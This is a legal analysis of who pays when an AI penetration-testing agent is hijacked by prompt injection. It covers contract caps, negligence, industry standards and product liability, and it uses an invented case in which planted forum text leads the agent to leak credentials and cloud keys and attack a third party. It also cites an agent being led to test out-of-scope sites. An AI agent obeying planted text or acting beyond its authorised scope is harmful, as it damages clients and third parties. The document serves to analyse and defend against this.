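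Naming AI agents in a contract doesn't necessarily help the client. Strike defines its AI agents as its proprietary systems and has clients acknowledge that the agents process their data. This helps a claimant show whose software acted, but it doesn't commit Strike to pay for damage. A seller could also use a contract to shift risk to the customer. The AWS Service Terms (2026) do this for an incident response service, excluding liability for actions AWS takes under a customer's "pre-authorizations". If a seller of testing agents used the same wording, it could argue that one approval at the start covered everything the agent did afterwards. The customer would answer that it had approved a test, not a hijacker's use of the agent.

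In its article for buyers, XBOW recommends more protection than its standard terms provide. It advises that contracts define responsibility for the agent's behaviour, and that indemnities deal with activity outside the scope, harm to third parties and failures of safety controls. XBOW's standard indemnity to customers covers none of these. However, an individual order form overrides the standard terms, so a large customer may be able to negotiate better protection.

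### The argument over standard exclusions

The international law firm Clifford Chance argues in *Agentic AI* (February 2026) that suppliers are selling agents under contracts designed for passive software. If ordinary accounting software produces a wrong figure, an employee can catch it, but an agent can act on the figure before anyone sees it. The resulting losses are likely to be lost revenue, lost data and claims from third parties, which standard contracts exclude or severely limit. The cap on liability is also often small compared with the losses that aren't excluded. Clifford Chance adds that customers may have no contractual right to see the agent's logs or to get the supplier's help in an investigation. After a hijacking, that could leave a client unable to prove what happened.

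The argument applies well to these terms. The PocketOS case shows that an agent can destroy data in seconds, and the losses excluded in the table are largely those a hijacked agent would cause. But suppliers shouldn't necessarily bear all of these losses, and Clifford Chance acknowledges that there is often a trade-off between price and a fair division of liability.

Suppliers have several arguments for capping their liability. The client knows what its systems are worth, decides whether to test live systems or a copy, and controls the backups. A testing firm that charges a small shop and a large retailer the same $40,000 can't easily account for the difference in their potential losses. The firm may also face many claims at once, because a planted message that works on one client's test may work on every test using the same agent that week. Twenty such claims might bankrupt a firm that could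 survive one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one test in a thousand ends like the retailer's case. If the testing firm were fully liable for the retailer's $1,500,000 loss, it would pay an average of $1,500 per test, less than 4% of its fee. The firm could afford that average, but a single claim would use up the fees from about 38 tests.

The cap also gives the firm less reason to be careful. With the cap in place, each such hijacking costs the firm $240,000 if the supplier cannot recover anything. That is the firm's own $200,000 loss plus the $40,000 it owes the retailer. If this happens in one test in a thousand, the firm loses an average of $240 a test, while the combined loss to everyone averages $2,300. A safeguard that prevented all such hijackings for $500 a test would save the group far more than it cost, but the firm would lose money by buying it. The firm might still buy it to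 protect its reputation, or because the supplier might win a claim against the firm.

Technology contracts often compromise by setting a higher liability cap for security breaches than for other claims. This still limits the supplier's liability but gives it more reason to prevent the losses it is best placed to prevent. For a security agent, the parties could base this cap on how sensitive the agent's credentials are, which would also encourage the client to hand over fewer of them.

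### When courts refuse to enforce a cap

In the United States, whether a liability cap is enforceable varies by state. Courts usually enforce caps between businesses, even against claims of ordinary negligence. Many refuse if the party relying on the cap caused the harm deliberately or was grossly negligent, which roughly means it failed to take even slight care. Some contracts, including Horizon3.ai's, state these exceptions. Horizon3.ai's terms are governed by California law, under which a party cannot limit its damages for wilful injury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025. XBOW's terms are governed by Delaware law. Delaware courts readily enforce contracts between businesses, but they do not let a party use one to protect itself from liability for its own deliberate fraud.

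The exception to the liability cap for wilful misconduct will rarely help the victim of a hijacking, because it covers misconduct by the party relying on the cap, not by the hijacker. The exception for gross negligence is more likely to help. A testing firm would be at serious risk of losing its cap if it ran an agent with unrestricted credentials, on a machine holding other clients' secrets, after reading warnings about that exact product. It would probably keep the cap if the agent was well isolated and the attack was of a new kind.

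*Delta v. CrowdStrike* is the most closely watched test of this route. CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from attack, and in July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update that disabled their machines. Delta Air Lines sued on 25 October 2024, claiming more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses, ASIS International reports. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already told Delta that their contract limited liability to less than $10 million. Delta might recover only 1% or 2% of its claim unless it can prove gross negligence or find another way around the limit.

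On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike proceed, including the gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had first tried the update on a single computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the passage in which Ellerbe held that this was enough to state a claim. The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim over an alleged unauthorised back door. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Ellerbe dismissed one fraud claim and narrowed another, and that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

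At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Ellerbe did not find that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that the cap had failed. The case also differs from a hijacking because CrowdStrike itself sent out the faulty code and no outsider was involved. But the same reasoning could apply to a hijacking. A client would look for a simple, obvious check that the firm skipped, such as confirming that the agent could not reach the firm's own cloud keys.

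In *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave*, filed in a federal court in Nevada in December 2015, a casino operator sued the security firm it had hired in 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data. Affinity alleged breach of contract, gross negligence and fraud, among other things. It said Trustwave had reported that the breach was contained, but that in 2014 a penetration test by another firm turned up suspicious activity and a second investigator found that the intruders still had access. Trustwave denied wrongdoing. The case does not appear to have produced a published judgment on who was at fault, so it mainly shows how a client might frame its claim. Affinity objected to what Trustwave told it as well as to the quality of the work. A client could do the same if a testing firm had falsely assured it that the firm's agent was safe from prompt injection, and a contract's cap on liability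 for poor performance may not limit a claim based on that assurance.

### The UK test of reasonableness

In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 makes many liability caps enforceable only if they are reasonable, but no general rule defeats a cap because of gross negligence. Between businesses, the reasonableness test applies to terms that limit liability for negligence, and to terms that limit liability for breach of contract when one side deals on the other's written standard terms. The party relying on the cap must show that it was fair and reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the cap is a sum of money, the court looks in particular at the resources that party could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. No contract can limit liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, but that will rarely matter in a case about stolen data.

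Whether courts enforce a cap on liability depends on the circumstances, as two software cases show. In *St Albans v International Computers*, faulty software led a council to set a local tax too low, and the trial judge put its loss at about £1.3 million. The supplier relied on a £100,000 cap, but the courts refused to enforce it, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance and had not justified so low a cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a business claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system that had cost it roughly £105,000. The Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the price paid because two experienced companies of similar bargaining strength had negotiated the deal.

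A testing firm that caps its liability at its fee therefore has a fair chance of enforcing the cap against a large retailer whose lawyers negotiated the contract. Its chances are worse against a small business that had to accept the firm's standard terms, especially if the firm is insured for many times the cap.

A British customer of an American seller may not get this protection. Horizon3.ai's terms include a UK clause that preserves liability for death, personal injury, fraud and anything else the law forbids a party to exclude, but California law governs the contract as a whole. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law only in limited circumstances, such as when one party imposed that choice mainly to escape the Act.

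### Outsiders to the contract

The testing firm can't use the $40,000 cap against the supplier in the invented case, because the supplier signed no contract. In English law, a 1999 Act sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract term meant to benefit it, and US law has a similar doctrine. Neither lets two companies use a contract to impose a burden on a third.

The supplier may still recover nothing, since the economic loss rule may defeat a negligence claim. The contracting parties can decide between themselves who will finally pay. If the supplier wins against the testing firm and the retailer has given the firm an indemnity, the retailer must reimburse the firm. If the retailer is insolvent and can't do so, the firm still owes the supplier the full amount.

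### What the retailer recovers

If the retailer proves a breach of contract and the cap holds, it recovers at most $40,000 and bears the other $1,460,000. It may recover less, because the exclusions apply before the cap. A testing firm with exclusions worded like Horizon3.ai's could argue that the whole loss came from a breach of system security and that it owes nothing.

The following table shows how the other clauses affect how much each party pays. It adds two assumptions to the original facts: $500,000 of the retailer's loss is the cost of investigation and repair and $1,000,000 is lost trade, and the supplier wins its full $600,000 from the testing firm. Each row divides the same total of $2,300,000.

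| Outcome | Retailer bears | Testing firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap holds, no indemnity | $1,460,000 | $840,000 |
| Cap holds, retailer must indemnify the firm | $2,060,000 | $240,000 |
| Cap fails, exclusion of lost trade holds, no indemnity | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Cap and exclusion both fail, no indemnity | $0 | $2,300,000 |

The indemnity shifts $600,000 to the retailer, fifteen times the $40,000 cap, yet a buyer comparing quotes may look only at the cap. With the indemnity, the retailer bears almost 90% of the total, including a supplier's loss from an attack by the testing firm's own agent. Removing the indemnity would help the retailer more than doubling the cap, which would bring it only another $40,000.

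The testing firm can try to recover its losses from the agent's maker, but as the maker's customer it faces the same kinds of clauses. If it paid the maker $30,000 over the previous year, a cap based on 12 months' fees would limit its claim to that amount. The firm may also have had no right to use the agent for this job. XBOW's standard terms forbid customers to use the service "for the benefit of a third party", and their protection against claims for lost profits and indirect loss doesn't cover a customer's breach of that rule. A testing firm that buys an agent on terms like these needs a separate agreement with the maker before it runs the agent for a client. Without one, the maker may have a defence to the firm's claim after a hijacking, and a claim of its own against the firm.

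## When is the operator negligent?

In the invented case, the supplier and the retailer can both sue the testing firm for negligence, and the retailer can also sue for breach of contract. To succeed in negligence, each must prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm was careless, and that this carelessness caused a loss that the law compensates.

No reported judgment appears to deal with a hijacked security agent, so the answers have to come from older cases and lawyers' predictions. The fullest prediction is a statement on liability for AI harms under English law, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice. The final version, published in July 2026, concludes that English courts can apply ordinary negligence law to AI. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026)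 predicts that judges will find it persuasive. MacKenzie, a retired American judge, reaches much the same conclusion about US law in *AI Tort Liability* (2025).

### Why software is not an agent in law

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. If this rule covered software, a victim could make the firm pay by showing only that the security agent did something no careful tester would do.

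In law, agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. Software can't agree to anything, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) therefore rejects calls to treat AI agents like human ones, and describes them as tools. It adds that the law restrains human agents partly by making them pay when they exceed their authority, a threat that doesn't deter software. The UKJT reaches the same result for English law. Mishcon de Reya explain that a firm can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, but not for the AI itself.

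If a human tester carelessly types the retailer's password into a stranger's fake login page, the tester's employer pays. If a security agent does the same thing, the victim has to find a person who was careless, such as the engineer who gave the agent a powerful account or the manager who bought the product without checking it. If nobody was careless, the victim bears the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls". So a testing firm that replaces people with software may escape some claims it would once have lost, which seems hard to justify.

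The gap may be narrow in practice, because there are many ways to be careless with an agent. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists several that the UKJT thinks would probably make a professional negligent, including failing to investigate a new AI system before using it, putting a client's confidential information into a system that doesn't protect it, and failing to oversee what the system produces. A testing firm could do all three by running an unfamiliar agent unsupervised overnight with the client's real passwords.

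### Duty and purely financial loss

The retailer can fairly easily show that the firm owed it a duty of care, since the firm agreed to do skilled work for it. But a negligence claim may add little to its contract claim, because a well-drafted liability cap covers both. Many US courts also bar one party to a contract from suing the other in negligence for purely financial loss, with exceptions for some professions. The retailer would allege negligence mainly to prove gross negligence, which might defeat the cap.

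No contract bars the supplier's claim, but its $600,000 loss consists of bills and lost trade, so the claim faces the economic loss rule or its English counterpart. Courts worry that, without such rules, one mistake could lead to endless claims. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen digging up a road cut the power to a factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on other metal it could have processed while the power was off. By that reasoning, a supplier whose equipment the hijacker had ruined would have a stronger claim than one whose website went down for a week. A supplier whose data the hijacker wiped would fall between the two, because courts have disagreed about whether lost data is damage to property.

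English law makes an exception when the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. The exception is unlikely to apply here because the testing firm never dealt with the supplier.

In the United States, the outcome depends on state law. Hackers stole card data from the payment processor Heartland, and the banks that had issued the cards paid to replace them and refund fraudulent charges. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland* (2013), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law let the banks' negligence claim go ahead, partly because they were an identifiable group whose losses Heartland could foresee. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), another federal appeals court rejected similar claims against a supermarket chain under Illinois and Missouri law. The supplier would want a court that followed *Lone Star* and evidence that the testing firm knew about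 the supplier, such as a network diagram showing its connection to the retailer.

Negligence law also differs between EU countries. Germany's general rule covers harm to property and health but not purely financial loss, while French law has no comparable bar. The same supplier might therefore win its claim in France but lose it in Germany.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

If the firm owed a duty, the next question is what a reasonable firm would have done. The best-known method for answering it comes from an American shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had been on board to raise the alarm, two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Judge Hand had to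 decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

Judge Hand's answer depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of taking adequate precautions. Omitting the precautions is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand held that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges in the crowded wartime harbour.

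The same method works on the invented case. Suppose the testing firm could have spent $3,000 to run the agent on a machine that held nothing else and could connect only to the listed targets, using accounts that the retailer created for the test and deleted afterwards. Suppose also that without these precautions, 1 test in 200 ends in a hijacking like this one. L is $2.1 million, which excludes the firm's own $200,000 loss because L covers only harm to others.

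P × L = 1/200 × $2,100,000 = $10,500

The precautions cost less than a third of the loss they would be expected to prevent, so omitting them looks careless.

That result depends heavily on the assumed chance. The two sides of the formula balance at 1 in 700. If only 1 test in 1,000 ended this way, the expected loss would be $2,100 and the firm would not be negligent under the formula. Nobody appears to have published a rate for security agents. The lowest success rate in the prompt injection competition described earlier was also 0.5%, or 1 in 200, but that is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that a test goes wrong also depends on how often anyone plants hostile text. The supplier's expert would emphasise how easy it is to plant such text, and the firm's expert would reply that no hijacking of a paid test has become public. Courts seldom insist on actual numbers, so in practice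 the parties mostly use the formula to identify what to argue about.

Hand's formula also treats the precautions as if they removed the whole risk, which no defence against hijacking does. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a US group of lawyers and other specialists, compares two levels of protection instead. The security consultancy HALOCK gives the test as

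B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂,

where H is the harm, 1 marks the protection the defendant had, and 2 marks the alternative. If the inequality holds, the defendant should have used the alternative. The testing firm's precautions would have cost an extra $3,000, so they needed to remove only $3,000 of the $10,500 risk, or about 29%. A firm therefore can't excuse itself by pointing out that isolation sometimes fails.

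In *Carroll Towing*, the court used the formula to judge whether the barge's owner, who was seeking damages, had been careless. The owner recovered only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking because it shared the blame. A court could likewise find the retailer partly at fault, and might reduce its damages, if the retailer gave the agent an administrator's account when an ordinary shopper's account would have been enough.

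### What careful operators do

Much of the evidence about reasonable care will come from industry guidance. The guidance for security agents is new but fairly consistent.

Before a test, the operator should check that the client owns the targets. Shah's *AI Pentesting*, a list of minimum safety requirements from the testing company Aikido, recommends checking this by technical means instead of taking the customer's word. It also recommends that software inspect every outgoing request and block any address that is not on the approved list, because agents "will drift eventually". Commands should run in a sealed environment, separate from the planning software and from other customers' tests. Aikido sells a product with a similar design, so the list may favour its own approach. The list still helps a claimant who has to prove that hijacking was foreseeable, because it states that prompt injection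 "should be expected".

Vervier advises companies to create accounts used only for penetration tests and to change the credentials immediately after each test. Vervier also suggests searching user-generated content for planted references, which might have turned up the post on the retailer's forum.

People need to be able to intervene while the test is running. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for an emergency stop button, and for human approval of anything ambiguous, high-risk or done after a successful break-in. It also calls for a fixed list of destructive commands that the agent can't run under any circumstances. Hanstock, a barrister who specialises in this area, says agents need such rules even where experienced people may not. A human tester "cannot be reprogrammed by reading a webpage" and will slow down by instinct on seeing a server struggle, whereas an agent needs a coded limit.

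Hanstock points out that after something has gone wrong, someone has to reconstruct the agent's work from logs the agent itself produced, so the operator should keep a copy where the agent can't alter it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) recommends keeping the prompts, permissions, approvals and security alerts as well. These records can also hurt the operator. Alston & Bird say that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could help prove criminal intent. The same facts would support a negligence claim more easily, because negligence doesn't require intent.

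### Which norms are binding

Most of this guidance is voluntary. Private firms are free to ignore the NIST testing guide, which predates AI agents. Government guidance on AI agents in general is also voluntary. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency recommends explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, live monitoring, and a way to halt them (ASD, 2026). The American cyber security agency, CISA, encourages organisations to evaluate and monitor AI tools before deploying them, according to Alston & Bird.

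The most detailed standard is the Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (*APTS*) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. The April 2026 version contains 173 requirements in three tiers. A system that meets the 72 requirements in the first tier will not test outside its scope, can be stopped immediately, and leaves an audit trail. Across the three tiers, 23 requirements deal with resisting manipulation, including prompt injection. The standard applies equally to companies that sell agents and companies that build them for their own use. But OWASP has no certification body for it and requires no outside audit, so operators may assess themselves. *APTS* is at version 0.1.0, and a rival draft from the Cloud Security Alliance describes it as early-stage.

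CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, went further on 28 July, when it announced new requirements for AI-enabled penetration testing and independent assessment of the firms that apply (Simpson, 2026). The accreditation module is optional, but firms that take it on are subject to CREST's complaints and discipline process (Infosecurity Magazine, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). Ten firms were the first to pass (Infosecurity Magazine, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

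Some rules bind those who join a scheme or work in a regulated industry. Firms in the UK government's CHECK scheme must follow the National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK Scheme Standard*. It requires a security certificate for systems that hold customers' test information, and a named person accountable for technical oversight of each test. Bug-bounty platforms, which arrange rewards for outsiders who find security flaws, contractually require them to stay within each company's testing scope, and many companies restrict automated scanning. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some financial firms to undergo advanced tests and sets conditions for the testers, including professional indemnity insurance. Some of these rules apply to a firm whose agent is hijacked, although they were not written for that situation.

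A voluntary standard can also become binding if the client writes it into the contract. OWASP numbers its requirements partly for this purpose. A retailer could require the first tier and would then have a claim for breach of contract if the firm did not meet it.

### Custom as evidence of care

Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the matter. The leading American case is another of Hand's, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if their crews had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A testing firm therefore can't win just by showing that its competitors also leave secret keys within an agent's reach. Hand was more cautious about overriding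 custom in *Carroll Towing*, where he suggested that it might decide whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

English courts give professionals more protection. They ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted in the same way, although they can reject a practice that makes no logical sense. A testing firm may not yet have such a body of opinion to rely on. Only 9% of respondents to a CREST survey reported using autonomous, agent-based testing, so the firm could call few experts with long experience of it. A court would therefore probably give more weight to published standards, even unfinished ones, and a firm that ignored all of them would have to explain why.

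### Whether the hijacker's crime excuses the firm

A claimant also has to show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. Suppose the firm carelessly left its cloud keys where the agent could reach them. That explains the firm's own loss, but not necessarily the supplier's, because the hijacker used the agent itself to attack the supplier. Even the best-protected open-source agents in the tests described earlier could attack other people's systems. The supplier would have a stronger argument that nothing stopped the agent from connecting to an unlisted address.

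Missing records don't necessarily defeat the claim. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that a court can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty, and that experts can run simulations with different safeguards. An agent may behave differently on each run, but a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. If the attack reached the supplier in 80 of 100 reruns without an address block and in none with one, that would be good evidence that a block would have prevented the damage. If the firm's poor isolation and the retailer's overpowered account combined to cause one loss, the supplier might instead rely on a rule, described by Mishcon de Reya, that it can be enough for each careless party to have materially contributed to the damage.

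The operator's best argument is that a criminal caused the harm. The UKJT compares AI with knives. A manufacturer knows that some buyers will misuse its knives, but it generally isn't liable for a stabbing because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields notes that an AI developer or deployer may still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if they could and should have prevented the misuse.

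An older principle leads to the same result as those exceptions. If conduct is careless because a criminal might take advantage of it, the crime doesn't excuse the carelessness. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, contains this rule, and courts have applied similar reasoning to hacking. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the hackers' crime did not free an employer from its duty to protect staff data that it had stored insecurely. The main reason to isolate a security agent is that someone may hijack it, so a firm that failed to isolate its agent would struggle to argue that the hijacking excuses the failure.

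In England, the answer may depend on who is suing. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it because the decorator should have locked the door. The retailer's claim is quite like that one. The supplier's claim looks more like *P Perl v Camden* (1984), in which burglars got into a council's unsecured empty flat and broke through the wall into the shop next door. The council did not have to pay the shop.

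The supplier could answer that the council had only left a flat empty, while the testing firm brought in and ran a tool made for breaking into computers. English law sometimes imposes a duty on whoever creates a source of danger. The UKJT thinks such cases against AI developers and others in the supply chain will be rare, and that the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be. A security agent is specialised and dangerous by design, so the supplier would have a better argument than most, though the point remains open.

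The UKJT treats an AI system's autonomous acts differently from misuse. According to Freshfields, the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A hijacking fits both descriptions, because a stranger planted the text and the agent then chose the commands. Misuse seems the better fit, since the agent was serving the stranger's ends. But the second exception for misuse would then apply to a firm that had skipped a cheap and widely recommended precaution. If a court accepts that reasoning, proof of the firm's carelessness will also largely prove causation.

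Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* says that if incidents with autonomous agents become more common, defendants will find it harder to claim they couldn't have foreseen one. It also notes that although California now bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, they can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

### Dividing the supplier's loss

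Suppose the supplier overcomes all of this, and an American jury assigns 50% of the responsibility for the supplier's $600,000 loss to the hijacker, 40% to the testing firm and 10% to the retailer. The retailer isn't automatically liable for the carelessness of an independent firm it hired, so its 10% must be for its own mistake, such as giving the agent an account with too much access.

Nobody can find the hijacker, so someone else must bear the hijacker's half of the $600,000 in damages. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the firm pays $240,000, the retailer pays $60,000, and the supplier doesn't recover the other $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full $600,000 from the firm, which then has to pursue the others for their shares.

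States differ on this, and many use a mixture of rules. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if its own share is above 50%, and it can ask the jury to assign a share to an unknown criminal. With a 40% share, the firm would normally owe $240,000 there. The Restatement (Third) of Torts proposes that defendants who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong should cover the wrongdoer's share as well as their own, which would bring the firm's bill to $540,000.

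In England, two parties who carelessly cause the same damage are each liable for all of it. The one that pays can claim a fair contribution from the other. With the hijacker missing, a court might keep the 4 to 1 ratio between the firm's share and the retailer's.

| Rule | Firm pays | Retailer pays | Supplier goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $240,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Firm also covers the hijacker's share | $540,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
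| Joint and several, retailer contributes nothing | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several, retailer contributes a fifth | $480,000 | $120,000 | $0 |

Under several liability, the amount the firm owes also depends on how angry the jury is with the hijacker. If the jury assigned 90% of the fault to the hijacker, 8% to the firm and 2% to the retailer, the firm would owe $48,000 for the same careless act. Some states avoid this by refusing to compare a deliberate wrong with a careless one.

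The table leaves out any indemnity from the retailer, which could make the retailer pay the firm's share of the damages however the jury divided the blame.

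## Can the maker be sued for a defective product?

In every outcome described so far, the agent's maker pays little or nothing, even though it decided whether a hijacker could reach secret keys through the agent and whether the agent could connect to a stranger's server. The testing firm can sue the maker under their contract, up to the liability cap. The retailer and the supplier have no contract with the maker, so they would rely on product liability law.

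A product liability claim depends on the condition of the product, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that an employee was careless. The biggest obstacle in the hypothetical case is the kind of loss.

### What makes a product defective

A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its maker's design. Every copy of a program is the same, so claims about software usually concern its design or its warnings.

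Courts in some American states ask whether a design was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A buyer might well expect a security tool to resist hijacking, but a professional tester who has read about prompt injection might not. Most states weigh the danger of the design against the cost of making it safer, at least for complicated products. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, in its 1998 volume on products, generally requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. In California, by contrast, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

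### A weakness with no complete fix

The maker will say that nobody knows how to build an agent that can't be hijacked, so no safer design was available. This is a good answer to a claim that the agent was defective merely because someone hijacked it, but not to a claim that the design let the hijacker do too much afterwards.

General Motors lost a similar argument in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), after a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The company argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions because collisions are not an intended use of cars. A federal appeals court held that crashes are foreseeable, so a maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause and is liable for the extra injury that a better design would have avoided. Hijackings of AI agents are also foreseeable, and makers can limit the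 damage from them.

Each victim in the invented case would need to propose a different design.

| Loss | Safer design | Evidence for it | Maker's likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's cloud keys | Keep keys out of reach of the part of the agent that runs commands | Strix protected its secret keys when Pasquini and colleagues attacked it | The firm left its keys on the wrong machine |
| Attack on the supplier | Separate software blocks every address outside the scope | Aikido recommends this, and AWS says its agent does it | Richard Fan got the AWS agent to test sites outside Fan's control |
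| Retailer's credentials | The agent sends credentials only to login services that the client has listed | Clients normally know which services they use | Vervier says such lists fail for companies that run their own login service |

The firm has the best evidence, because a competing product that already has the feature is good proof that the feature is practical. The supplier's case is also fairly strong. A safer design only has to reduce the risk, so an address block could qualify even though Fan's success shows that it can fail. The retailer's case is the weakest because nobody appears to have published a test of the design it would propose.

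A maker can spread the cost of a safer design over every test its agent runs. Suppose it would cost $600,000 to build the first two designs in the table, which protect against the firm's $200,000 loss and the supplier's $600,000 loss. Suppose also that 1 test in 1,000 would otherwise end in a hijacking like this one, and that the new designs prevent half of the damage. They then save

1/2 × 1/1,000 × $800,000 = $400 per test,

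and pay for themselves after 1,500 tests. A maker whose agent runs 50,000 tests a year would struggle to justify leaving them out. A start-up with 20 customers might manage it.

Claimants have an easier case when the defect is an ordinary programming mistake, such as CAI's failure to sanitize a username. Programmers have known how to avoid that kind of error for decades, and the corrected code is itself the safer design.

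Makers might also argue that their agents are unavoidably unsafe but not defective. A comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) treats some products this way, provided that the maker prepares them properly and gives a warning. Its examples include the rabies vaccine of the time, which had serious side effects but protected against a deadly disease. Courts have mostly limited this rule to drugs and medical devices, and the comparison with security agents is weak because a client can hire people to test its website instead.

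### Warnings

A maker must also warn about foreseeable risks that users would not otherwise know about. Courts often excuse makers from telling expert users what people in their trade already know, so a general statement that the agent may be vulnerable to prompt injection adds little for a testing firm. A specific warning is more useful. For example, a maker could tell operators that a hijacker can read every key on the machine, so they should remove other clients' secrets before a test. A firm that received no such warning has a reasonable claim if it can show that it would have acted on one.

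Makers have reason to rely on warnings because they cost much less than redesign, but under the Restatement (Third) a warning generally cannot replace a reasonable safer design. The supplier's position shows why, since it never saw the manual and could not have protected itself however clearly the maker warned the testing firm. A clear warning would still help the maker if the firm ignored it, because the maker could argue that the firm's carelessness was the real cause.

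### Whether software is a product in US law

American product law developed around physical goods. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also counts other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, although it suggested in passing that software that fails to work as intended might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was not a product under that state's law.

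The best-known ruling on a modern AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character. Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 and argued, among other things, that strict liability should apply. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, describes the ruling more broadly, as classifying the chatbot as a product.

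That distinction should help the victims of a hijacked security agent. They would be complaining about commands the software ran and keys it exposed, which is much more like complaining about a faulty machine than about a misleading book.

But *Garcia* has limited weight as a precedent, because it is one trial judge's decision that a case could continue, and no jury or appeals court considered the point. The court dismissed the lawsuit in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The case does not appear to have been reopened. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, which covered several families' cases. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects a long series of lawsuits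 over the questions the settlements left open.

A Miami jury went further in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the software was part of a car. In August 2025, it decided that Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system had a defective design and inadequate warnings. A driver using it had looked down for a dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman who was standing nearby. The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, so Tesla owed that share of the compensation, plus punitive damages. The maker of a security agent could likewise ask a jury to put most of the blame on the hijacker. It could also argue that its software is not a product and that the damage is not the kind of injury product liability law covers. Tesla could not make those arguments about a car that had killed someone.

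### Lost data and lost revenue

The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle than the definition of a product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on supertankers damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that the ships' operators could not use a product liability claim to recover repair costs and lost income. A commercial buyer can protect itself against such losses in its contract, whereas product liability protects people and their other property. Most states have a similar rule.

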